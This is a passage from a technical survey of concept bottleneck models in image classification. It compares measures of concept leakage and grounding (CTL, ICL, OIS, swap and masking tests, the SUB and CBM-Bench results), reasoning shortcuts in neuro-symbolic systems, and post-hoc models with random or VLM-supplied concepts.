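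*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger surplus. It tested six CBMs on CUB and on two photo datasets with labelled object parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a predictor given the true concept values is right about 12 per cent of the time. The table gives task accuracy, with concept accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Concept values | CUB (%) | PartImageNet (%) | Pascal-Part (%) |
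|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive CBM | Hard | 72 (96) | 9 (98) | 58 (97) |
| Stochastic CBM, correlations per image | Hard | 73 (96) | 10 (98) | 70 (96) |
| Stochastic CBM, fixed correlations | Hard | 73 (96) | 10 (98) | 52 (96) |
| Standard CBM | Soft | 70 (95) | 71 (99) | 80 (96) |
| CEM | Vectors | 73 (96) | 75 (98) | 81 (96) |
| Minimal CBM | Soft, with noise added in training | 74 (72) | 72 (98) | 83 (77) |
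| Ordinary network | None | 73 | 77 | 89 |

On PartImageNet, the three models without hard values exceed the limit by about 60 points and come close to the ordinary network. The hard models stay just below the limit, although their concept accuracy is about the same. A model can therefore predict its concepts almost perfectly and still get most of its task accuracy from other information. Most CBMs will not show such a large gap, because a list of 40 coarse concepts for 158 classes is unusually poor.

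A model can leak even when its surplus is zero. On CUB, the majority vote gives every species its own combination of attributes, so the true concepts allow 100 per cent accuracy and no model can show a surplus. On other datasets, encoder errors can hide a leak by keeping accuracy below the limit that the true concepts set. Researchers also have to estimate that limit by training a classifier on the true concepts, and a weak classifier would make models without leakage appear to leak.

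### Correcting every concept

Another common test is to replace all the predicted concepts with their true values. Parisini and colleagues take a poor result as proof of leakage, but warn that a good result does not rule it out.

The knee example shows that a leaking model can have an intervention score of zero. When a radiologist enters the true values, the model's accuracy drops from 100 to 75 per cent. The best head trained on true values also reaches 75 per cent, so the score is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The score is high only if the model's head does much worse on true values than a head trained on them. This happened in the other knee example, where the label was "yes" if exactly one of two signs was present. Accuracy fell to 25 per cent, while a head of the same simple kind could have reached 75 per cent, so the score is 0.50.

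A poor result when the head is given true concept values is not conclusive evidence of leakage, because a head that has adjusted to an encoder's systematic errors can make wrong predictions from true values even if nothing has leaked.

Skirzyński and colleagues used a control that separates these effects. They trained models to classify drawings of robots into two types from body parts such as feet and antennae. They then intervened by rounding each model's concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding changes none of the model's yes-or-no answers, so a model that relied only on those answers would classify each drawing as before.

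A standard CBM using the concepts from the rule that generated the labels lost no accuracy when its own rounded answers replaced its concept values, and true values raised its accuracy by 25.4 points on the robots selected for correction. A label-free CBM gets its concept values from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. This CBM lost 11.3 points with its own rounded answers and 14.7 points with true values, so most of the loss came from overwriting the original values, whether or not the new ones were correct. A CEM lost 16.4 points with its own rounded answers even when it used the concepts from the labelling rule, but true values raised its accuracy by 18.0 points.

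Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the losses with automatically labelled concepts to leakage. But leakage may not explain the whole loss, because rounding also removes real uncertainty about the concepts, and they intervened on robots for which changing a concept was likely to change the prediction. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that the concepts in label-free models never take binary values, so researchers have to decide what activation should stand for "yes". Skirzyński and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

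The same contrast appeared on photographs of 25 bird species, where each photograph had its own attribute labels. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the human labels from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of a label-free CBM from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent. The bird figures come from a single training run.

### Shuffling and swapping

Researchers can also shuffle the concept labels among the training images before training the model. The labels then carry no information about the image or the task, so a model that used only its concepts could do no better than guess the most common class. Any higher accuracy must come from leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with random boundaries was similar, although their meaningless concepts still depended on the image. A shuffling test measures how much information an architecture and training scheme can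 leak through the concept layer, but a model trained on the real labels might leak less.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test the task head after training by giving it true concept values that have been shuffled, either between concepts or, within each concept, between images. If accuracy stays high after the first kind of shuffle, the head does not distinguish between concepts and may be counting how many are present. Counting is a fault in a bird classifier, but it is the correct rule if a knee is classed as severe when it has at least two signs.

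Their main test swaps parts between models. They train several CBMs separately on the same concepts and connect the encoder of one to the head of another:

swap drop = accuracy with the original encoder − accuracy with the other model's encoder

Suppose one knee model outputs 0.99 for a spur with calcification and 0.90 for a spur without it, and a second model does the reverse. Each model grades every knee correctly with its own head. If the models swap heads, they misgrade every knee with exactly one labelled sign, and accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent. If both models had used the same encoding, the swap would not have lowered accuracy.

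Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez first tested this on drawings of coloured shapes with ten concepts. As they lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, the intact models stayed almost perfect at the task, but accuracy after swapping fell to chance. Agreement with the true concepts also fell to chance, so an ordinary check of concept accuracy would also have revealed the problem. On CUB, with λ at 1, they trained five joint models and tested all 20 mismatched pairs. Swapping lowered accuracy by only 0.49 points on average, which they interpret as evidence that the models share a representation of the concepts.

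An older, informal experiment posted on an online forum suggests another explanation. It used CUB with individual labels instead of the majority vote. Joint models reached about 70 per cent accuracy and sequential ones about 40 per cent. Replacing the joint models' predicted concepts with the true values cut their accuracy to about 15 per cent, so they evidently leaked a great deal. Yet their heads worked almost as well with each other's encoders as with their own, because the encoders had started from the same pretrained network and encoded the extra information in similar ways. The codes no longer matched when the networks started from random weights, and matched poorly when the models used very different values of λ. The CUB models of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also started from shared pretrained weights, so their small swap drop is weak evidence against leakage. Swapping between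 models with different starting weights would be a stricter test.

### Impurity scores

The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) tests whether the model's value for one concept can be used to predict another concept. For each pair of concepts i and j, researchers train a small network to predict the true value of j from the model's value for i, and record its AUROC. They repeat this using the true value of i, then measure how far the two sets of AUROCs differ. A score of 0 means that the model's values predict other concepts no better than the true values do.

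The OIS misses the leak in the first knee example. The value for "spur" encodes calcification but not narrowing. Calcification has no label, so no network is trained to predict it. The score would be 0 even though the model leaks half a bit about every knee.

Parisini and colleagues also found practical problems with the score. It depends on freshly trained networks, so it varied widely when they measured the same model repeatedly. It was also well above zero for independently trained hard CBMs, about as high as for models that leaked heavily. A related measure, the Niche Impurity Score, measures whether a group of values jointly reveals a concept outside the group. In their tests, it was also high for hard CBMs and tended to be lower for models that leaked more.

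### The CTL and ICL scores

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores based on mutual information. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) expresses a concept's task leakage as a share of the uncertainty about the task label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more two concept values reveal about each other than the true values do:

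ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ)))

CTL and ICL both range from 0 to 1. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

Suppose both values in the knee example fully encode calcification, for instance with 0.99 or 0.90 for "present" and 0.10 or 0.01 for "absent". Half of all knees are severe, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The true value for "spur" gives 0.19 bits of information about severity. The model's value for "spur" encodes both the spur and calcification. If these two signs are both present or both absent, they determine the label. Otherwise, the label depends on narrowing. The model's value therefore removes half of the uncertainty, or 0.5 bits, and the CTL is 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.31.

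Each value encodes two independent signs and has an entropy of 2 bits. The two values share 1 bit of information, which is about calcification, so the first term of the ICL is 1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.5. The second term is zero because the true signs are independent, so the ICL is 0.5. Unlike the OIS, the ICL compares the model's values with each other, so it can detect information about a concept that nobody labelled.

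Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one score is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, they draw no conclusion about which model leaks more.

Both scores were close to zero for hard CBMs. To test them further, Parisini and colleagues trained 60 or 70 models on each of six datasets and compared every score with the intervention score. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for the CTL, from 0.48 to 0.86 for the ICL and from 0.27 to 0.82 for the OIS. The CTL correlated more strongly with the intervention score than the OIS did on all six datasets, but the ICL did so on only three. On one dataset the CTL's correlation was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.059). The intervention score is also an imperfect standard, since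 it can be zero for a model that leaks.

### Estimating leakage with two classifiers

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional information I(Y; Ĉ | C) for all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the task label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the model's concept values. Each classifier's average log loss estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label, and the difference between the losses estimates the leakage. For the knee model, the losses would ideally be 0.5 bits and 0 bits, which gives a leakage of 0.5 bits.

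The method was tested on artificial data in which some input features determined the true concepts and others leaked into the model's values. Moving features from the second group to the first should have lowered the estimate, and it did in nearly all settings. XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, gave the most consistent results. Some estimates were negative because of noise in the classifiers, although the true quantity cannot be negative. The method also misses any leaked information that the classifiers fail to decode.

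This measure and the two scores can give opposite results. In the example with exactly one of two signs, the conditional information is 0, but the CTL and ICL are both 1, their maximum.

### How the pattern of a leak affects its score

The next table shows the measures for four versions of the knee model. In the last version, the value for "spur" encodes whether the X-ray is bright, which is unrelated to the disease. The value for "narrowing" encodes whether brightness and calcification match, so that the X-ray is either bright with calcification or dark without it. Neither value alone contains any information about calcification, but a flexible head can compute it from both.

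| Where the values encode calcification | Surplus accuracy | Conditional information | OIS | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 points | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only when a sign is present | 25 points | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| In every value | 25 points | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Split between the two values | 25 points | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three models use the same missing sign to reach the same accuracy, but their CTL ranges from 0 to 0.31. CTL rises when several values repeat the same information and falls to zero when the information exists only in their combination. Ordinary training may rarely split information this way, but a CTL and ICL of zero do not rule it out.

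Averaging can also make a large leak look small. If each of 40 concepts leaked a separate fortieth of the information in the task label, the bottleneck would leak the whole label, but the CTL would be only 0.025. The average would also be low if one concept leaked heavily and 111 others leaked nothing. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage was often uneven between concepts, and recommend checking each concept's score before deciding which concepts are safe to correct.

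Alshami and colleagues found that CTL was almost zero in their hard models and higher in the others, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. They suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limited how much the soft models could leak. This is hard to reconcile with the 60-point surplus on PartImageNet, where concept accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent. Small leaks spread over many concepts would explain both the surplus and the modest average leakage.

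### Varying the causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to test the suspected causes one at a time.

Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. Above a λ of about 10, training put so much weight on the concepts that task accuracy sometimes fell or leakage rose again. The minimum was higher for logits than for probabilities, and raising λ helped logits less.

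To test incomplete concept sets, they removed about a third of the concepts from each dataset. The best accuracy a head could reach from true concepts fell from 100 per cent to between 66 and 79 per cent. Leakage increased in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and λ. With a high λ, the CTL was usually about the same as for a complete set, but the ICL remained higher. A researcher who measured only the CTL might have concluded that strong concept supervision had solved the problem.

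They also used linear heads for tasks that a linear rule could not solve. Leakage increased in seven of nine combinations, and a high λ generally did not prevent it. This weakens a common reason for choosing a linear head, that people can read its weights. If the head is too simple for the task, those weights may apply to values that no longer match the concepts.

### Concept embedding models

The CTL is hard to apply to a CEM's vectors because estimates of mutual information from a limited sample have a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the estimate for a single true value from the estimate for a 16-number vector would mix this bias with any real leakage. Parisini and colleagues left out the subtraction and compared CEMs with vectors of the same length.

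The vectors separated by task label as well as by concept, for every λ and every rate of training corrections that the researchers tried. Vectors that represented only their concepts would form just two clusters, one for "present" and one for "absent". Models whose vectors contained more information about the label had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy did not track task accuracy.

Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts, even though the true concepts in these datasets were almost unrelated. Meanwhile, the CTL and ICL of the concept probabilities fell. Because the head uses the vectors, a researcher who checked only the probabilities would have wrongly thought the model was improving.

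Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs are not interpretable. Without a baseline, their measurements cannot give the exact amount of leakage, because the concepts themselves contain some information about the task. The extra clusters are stronger evidence, although they come from three artificial datasets.

### Purity, location and substitution in CBM-Bench

Alshami and colleagues added tests of whether a concept value corresponds to one concept and responds to the right part of the image.

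Their purity score uses the variation of information, H(C | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | C), which is zero when each variable determines the other. They convert this distance d into an agreement of 1 / (1 + d). A concept's purity is its agreement with the best-matching model value minus its agreement with the second best. In the knee example, measured in bits, purity is 0.67 for a perfect encoder and 0.25 if both values fully encode calcification. Hard CBMs scored higher than soft ones on all three datasets. The maximum purity depends on how common the concepts are. For two independent concepts that each occur in one image in ten, even a perfect encoder scores only about 0.48, so purity is better for comparing models on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

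To test location, they measured what share of the positive contribution to a concept value came from the part of the image where people had marked the concept. One widely used mapping method gave averages of 26 to 40 per cent on CUB, 11 to 17 per cent on PartImageNet and 6 to 7 per cent on Pascal-Part. A map spread evenly over the image would score the same as the part's share of the area, so small parts tend to score low. Results also varied by method. On CUB, a second method gave 53 to 68 per cent, and the ranking of models from a third was unrelated to the ranking from either of the others. The results support a general finding of weak localisation better than they support any ranking of the models.

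A related score measured whether the highlighted regions looked similar across images with the same concept. It averaged 46 to 52 per cent on CUB and less on the other two datasets. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models often respond consistently to a region that is too large, such as the whole object.

The substitution test, which does not need such maps, uses artificial bird images in which one attribute has been replaced with another, producing combinations that no species in the training data has. The six models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 per cent of images, and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50 to 61 per cent. On ordinary CUB photographs, five of the six had a concept accuracy of 95 to 96 per cent. Alshami and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models memorised which attributes belong to each species.

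They also deleted concepts from the bottleneck one after another, starting with the most important, and averaged the accuracy over the deletions. On CUB, the average was 0.47 for the CEM and between 0.07 and 0.11 for the other models. On PartImageNet, it was 0.50 for the CEM and at most 0.09 for the others. A CEM can therefore still predict the right class after losing its supposedly most important concepts, which fits the finding that information about the label is spread across its vectors.

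Finally, they combined three of the results into an intervention risk:

risk = CTL + (1 − localisation) + (1 − purity)

Soft models usually had higher accuracy and higher risk than hard ones. Alshami and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, and it has the same problems as its components. A different mapping method would change the risk score, and a perfect encoder could still get less than a full purity score.

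CBM-Bench also covers five models that discover concepts without labels. It reports no leakage scores for them because the CTL requires a true concept value for comparison. Instead, it measures whether each discovered concept responds to one kind of visual feature, which cannot show whether the concept's value also carries other information about the task.

### Predictions that bypass the concepts

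All these scores measure information in the concept values, so they can fail to show that a model makes little use of those values. Skirzyński and colleagues computed the CTL and ICL for four architectures on the robot task, with one training run each.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

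The energy-based CBM predicts the robot's type directly from the image and switches to the concept values only after someone corrects a concept. Because its predictions don't depend on the concepts until then, the concepts contain little extra information, and the model appears almost free of leakage.

When CLIP had labelled the concepts, replacing the energy-based model's concept predictions with rounded versions of them lowered its accuracy on the selected robots by 44.5 points, compared with 11.3 points for the label-free CBM. The drop showed that the energy-based model had not used its concepts until the intervention forced it to.

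Researchers disagree about whether such a path counts as leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* makes an exception for side channels, since a model with one can legitimately exceed the accuracy its concepts allow. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts bypasses as a source of leakage because they let task information reach the prediction directly. Under either definition, a low CTL for such a model does not show that its predictions depend on the named concepts.

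## Accurate concepts that rest on the wrong evidence

A concept value can be free of leakage and still be based on the wrong evidence. For example, a detector for "black wings" might output only 0 or 1 and ignore the wing pixels. It could identify the species from the head and body, then map each species to its usual wing colour. On ordinary photographs the output would equal the true concept value, so it would contain no extra information. But the output would still be 1 for an albino crow, whose wings are white.

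This detector lacks grounding, meaning its value does not depend on the evidence that makes the concept true. The zebra-crossing unit in the driving example had the same defect. Leakage scores cannot detect it because they are computed from concept values, true concepts and task labels, without the image. Two encoders with identical outputs therefore get identical scores, even if they rely on different pixels. The saliency maps of Margeloiu and colleagues, which highlighted the whole bird for "wing pattern", gave an early hint of the problem, but a firmer test requires changing the input and measuring the effect on the concept value.

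### How species labels invite the failure

An encoder can match the majority-vote labels in CUB by recognising the species and outputting its usual attributes. Its concept loss is then as low as that of a perfect wing detector, so training does not favour the detector.

Concept accuracy can even favour an encoder that recognises the species and looks up its attributes. Suppose the wings are out of sight in one photograph in ten. The label for a crow is still "black wings", so an encoder that used only wing pixels would have to guess in those photographs, while one that recognised the crow by its head would be right. Species labels often don't match what annotators report for individual photographs. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) examined 17 attributes and found that when the species label was "present", the crowdworker's label for the individual photograph agreed only 57.5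 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers' mistakes explain only part of the disagreement.

Labelling each photograph separately weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because concepts also predict one another. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound for a predictor that never uses a concept's own evidence. Suppose s other concepts serve as clues. Each clue occurs with probability at least β, and when it occurs it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The predictor's error can then be as low as

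α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues that each occur in half of all images and mislead 2 per cent of the time, this is about 2.1 per cent. The second term shrinks that fast only if the clues occur independently, which bird attributes do not. Even without the exact figure, low concept error is weak evidence of grounding when concepts are strongly correlated.

### Changing the irrelevant parts of an image

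Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it, such as the pixels of the tail for "tail colour". They use three tests to check whether a concept value depends on anything outside that region.

- *Adversarial change:* hold the local region fixed and search for the change to the rest of the image that moves the concept value most.
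- *Exchange:* among images with the same true concept value, find the one whose predicted value differs most.
- *Masking:* black out the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compare the effects.

The adversarial test used drawings with one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape at one position gave no information about the others, and every model reached perfect concept accuracy. Changes outside a concept's local region could still shift its value by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth affected the size of this shift more than the number of weights did. Early stopping, weight penalties and adversarial training each failed to bring the average shift below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

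These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Masking, a milder change, moved the seven-layer model's values by 0.50 when it covered the right shape and by only 0.05 when it covered another one, so in that test the model depended mostly on the right evidence. The adversarial search shows that some pattern of irrelevant pixels can disturb the value, which is a weakness of neural networks in general, but not that such pixels determine the value in ordinary use.

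The masking results on photographs are more damaging. For CUB, Raman and colleagues covered the area around each body part. For COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. The table gives the average change in a concept value.

| Model | CUB, own region masked | CUB, other region masked | COCO, own region masked | COCO, other region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
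| Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, hiding the region a concept describes has almost the same effect on the model's value for that concept as hiding another region. If the concept were grounded, hiding its own region should have a much larger effect. Small changes alone are expected, because most attributes are absent from most birds, and hiding a tail that is not yellow should leave "yellow tail" near zero. In one photograph, the model's value for tail colour stayed the same after a black patch covered the tail.

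Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and probabilistic CBMs, partly because irrelevant changes affect them less. The CUB results give that advice little support, because covering the relevant part hardly affects those models either. This is what one would expect if they were predicting the concept from the rest of the bird.

The exchange test gave the most encouraging result. When the training data contained half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, the largest difference between images with the same true value fell to 0.06 on the drawings and 0.14 on the photographs. But the test only measures whether concept values are consistent, so a detector can do well on it while using the wrong evidence. For example, a detector that looked up wing colour by species would give every crow the same value and score zero, the best possible result.

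### Birds with one attribute replaced

A more direct experiment, as with the albino crow, is to change the concept itself and leave the rest of the bird alone. Bader and colleagues built a set of such images, called SUB. Photographs of a blue jay with a yellow crown do not exist, and an image generator asked for one tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. They averaged the two generation steps wherever the steps nearly agreed, strongly at first and less towards the end, and then discarded the second image.

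They made 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute and kept the 50 that a question-answering model rated most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked samples and removed unreliable pairings. The final set has 38,400 images, covering 33 species and 32 new attributes. Seventeen of those attributes are among the 112 usually used to train CBMs.

| Model and its training labels | New attribute detected (%) | Old attribute reported absent (%) | Concept accuracy on CUB (%) |
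|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species labels | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint CBM, species labels | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| Independent CBM, photograph labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM, photograph labels | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| CEM, species labels | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| Separate network per concept, species labels | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. A coin flip is a poor baseline, because it would also mark half of all absent attributes as present. The model with a separate network per concept shows the problem. It predicted "absent" almost every time, so it scored close to zero in the first column and perfectly in the second.

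The independent CBM trained on species labels still marked the old attribute as present in 48 per cent of images where it no longer appeared, compared with 3 per cent for people. Looking up each bird's attributes by species would produce the same error. Training on labels for individual photographs reduced the rate to 26 per cent, so species labels seem to cause part of the problem. But detection of the new attribute also fell, from 40.8 to 32.8 per cent. The better labels removed some of the reward for recalling the species, but they did not produce a good detector of crowns and wings.

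The models may have failed because generated pictures look different from photographs. Bader and colleagues chose the 33 species partly to limit this problem, because an ordinary bird classifier had correctly named all 20 generated test images of each one. Running the CBMs on generated birds with nothing replaced would show how much of the error remains. The six models in CBM-Bench also did badly on substituted attributes.

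General vision-language models, which learn from many captioned images, did somewhat better but not well. When they had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours, the best model chose the new attribute 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent by chance and 92.4 per cent for people. The models chose the old attribute in 18 to 27 per cent of images. Many newer CBMs get their concept labels from such models.

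### Reasoning shortcuts

In all these experiments, a label tied each value to its name during training. Without concept labels, a value can take on another concept's meaning. This happens in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network extracts the concepts, and fixed logical rules rather than a trained task head turn them into an answer. Engineers usually train these systems only on the final answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses the resulting failure, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives correct answers and follows its rules but its concepts have unintended meanings.

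Suppose a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that swaps the two concepts still makes the car stop in the right places. So does a network that turns on its "red light" concept for either a pedestrian or a red light. More data of the same kind cannot help, because the correct and faulty networks make the same stopping decision on every example. The difference appears when someone reuses the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which engineers put the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives at pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues also point out that a shortcut undermines the kind of verification that Xie and colleagues proposed.

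Marconato and colleagues describe a network that reads handwritten digits one at a time and learns only from their sums. The training set has two examples: images of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. A network could misread 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

Ten readings of the first pair add up to 9, and six readings of the second add up to 5. Together they give 60 readings that fit the data, only one of which is intended. The next table shows how quickly extra information narrows them down.

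| Added to the two sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| A concept label for 4 | 6 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 3 | 1 |
| A third sum, 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| The third sum and a concept label for 4 | 1 |

Two labels are enough to determine how the network reads all four digits here, because once it reads 4 correctly, it must also read 5 correctly to satisfy the rule. Adding a third sum has the same effect as labeling 4, so a richer set of tasks can partly replace concept labels.

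Labels are this effective only because the network reads each digit separately and in the same way. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with two bits and the rule "answer 1 if the bits differ". If the network can map each pair of bits to any pair, 16 mappings give correct answers on all four pairs, and 15 of them are shortcuts. Each labelled pair halves the number of remaining mappings, so all four pairs need labels to rule out every shortcut. If the network instead reads each bit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1, and one labelled bit rules it out.

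More generally, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, an unrestricted network has Mᴹ ways to map them onto one another without an error. Suppose the car also needs a green light before it may go. Of the eight combinations of pedestrian, red light and green light, seven mean "stop", which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings, all but one of them unintended. This count doesn't measure how likely training is to find each mapping, but Marconato and colleagues list many studies in which ordinary training ended in a shortcut.

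If a task has no shortcuts, any network that predicts the answers perfectly must also have learned the intended concepts, under conditions that include unlimited data, concepts determined by the input, and answers determined by the concepts. However, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Checking that no two concept values can be swapped is not enough, because three or more may still be able to rotate.

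A standard CBM has a label for every concept, so swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" would immediately raise its concept loss. It is vulnerable to shortcuts where labels are missing. Even complete labels determine which value belongs to which concept only for the kinds of input covered in training. The CUB models had a label for every attribute of every bird, yet many of their predicted values still tracked the species.

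### Probes as a bottleneck, and random concepts

Concept labels are expensive, and a post-hoc CBM doesn't need them for the images of its own task. An engineer freezes a trained network and adds a layer, in effect a set of linear probes, that converts the network's activations into concept values. A task head then learns to predict the answer from those values. The labels used to train the concept layer come from either another, richly labelled image collection or a vision-language model.

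Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that task accuracy, the usual measure of these models, can be high even when the concepts are meaningless. They replaced the learned concept layer with random numbers, so that each "concept" was a random mixture of activations, and trained only the head. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with real concept names did about as well as random layers of the same size.

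The head succeeds because it can undo the mixing. Suppose the network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a random layer computes

"striped" = 2a₁ + a₂

"furry" = a₁ − a₂

Adding the two values and dividing by 3 gives a₁. Subtracting twice "furry" from "striped" and dividing by 3 gives a₂. A linear head can include these steps in its weights and classify the image as the original network would. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations vary along only m independent directions, m random concepts are enough for a suitable head to reproduce the original predictions exactly. Activations usually vary along far fewer directions than a layer has units, so a concept list much shorter than the layer can preserve nearly everything in it. Mahinpei and colleagues had seen a similar effect with random boundaries through digit images.

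To test whether the concepts themselves were right, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of drawings in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture. It has 36 classes, so guessing is right about 3 per cent of the time. They compared the trained head with a fixed rule that computes the class correctly from true concepts but cannot compensate for wrong values.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy, trained head (%) | Task accuracy, fixed rule (%) |
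|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels, a quarter flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

All six models appear perfect or nearly perfect when judged by the trained head. The second row isolates the effect of using images from elsewhere. The concept detectors in that row were 98 per cent accurate on the abstract patterns they were trained on, and the labels were correct, but "striped" looked different in the drawings.

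Engineers can get some warning of this without concept labels for the new task. They train a classifier to tell the two image collections apart by their activations, measure its error ε, and compute 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the collections are indistinguishable and 2 if they are perfectly separable. Across pairs of four collections of Elements-style images, this number correlated at more than 0.9 with the concept layer's errors on the second collection.

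### Labels from vision-language models

In the third row of the table, the concepts were 98 per cent accurate even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. With random flips, the best value a detector can learn is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, and both round to the correct label. Rounding does not remove mistakes that follow a pattern. If a labelling model reports "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept layer can learn to detect water instead of boats.

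Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition on the labelling errors. Training on the supplied labels still finds the best detector for the true concept if

average of (supplied label − true label) × activation = 0

for every activation in the frozen network. They propose the correlation between errors and activations as a way to rank labelling models, and by that measure Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, comes out best, at 0.142, ahead of CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. Yet its concepts were by far the worst when the fixed rule had to use them. It rarely recognised the drawn shapes at all, and its 85 per cent concept accuracy probably came mostly from correct "absent" answers. The correlation measures how systematic the errors are and takes no account of their size, so on its own it is a poor guide to which labels to trust.

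*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tested the same practice on three image sets and gave all models the same list of concepts, so that differences would come from the labels and designs. The quality of the labels varied widely. On birds, 97 per cent of the attributes Grounding DINO marked as present were correct, and it found 90 per cent of those present. On simple three-dimensional shapes, 18 per cent of the attributes it marked were correct. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeller was the question-answering model LLaVA. Of the attributes it marked, 69 per cent were correct, and it found 67 per cent of those present.

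The table compares a CBM trained on human labels with two designs that use a vision-language model. The task score is F1, and the concept score is AUROC.

| Images | Model | Task score | Concept score | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Human-labelled CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Celebrities | Human-labelled CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
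| Celebrities | Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Celebrities | Vision-language-guided CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Human-labelled CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Vision-language-guided CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

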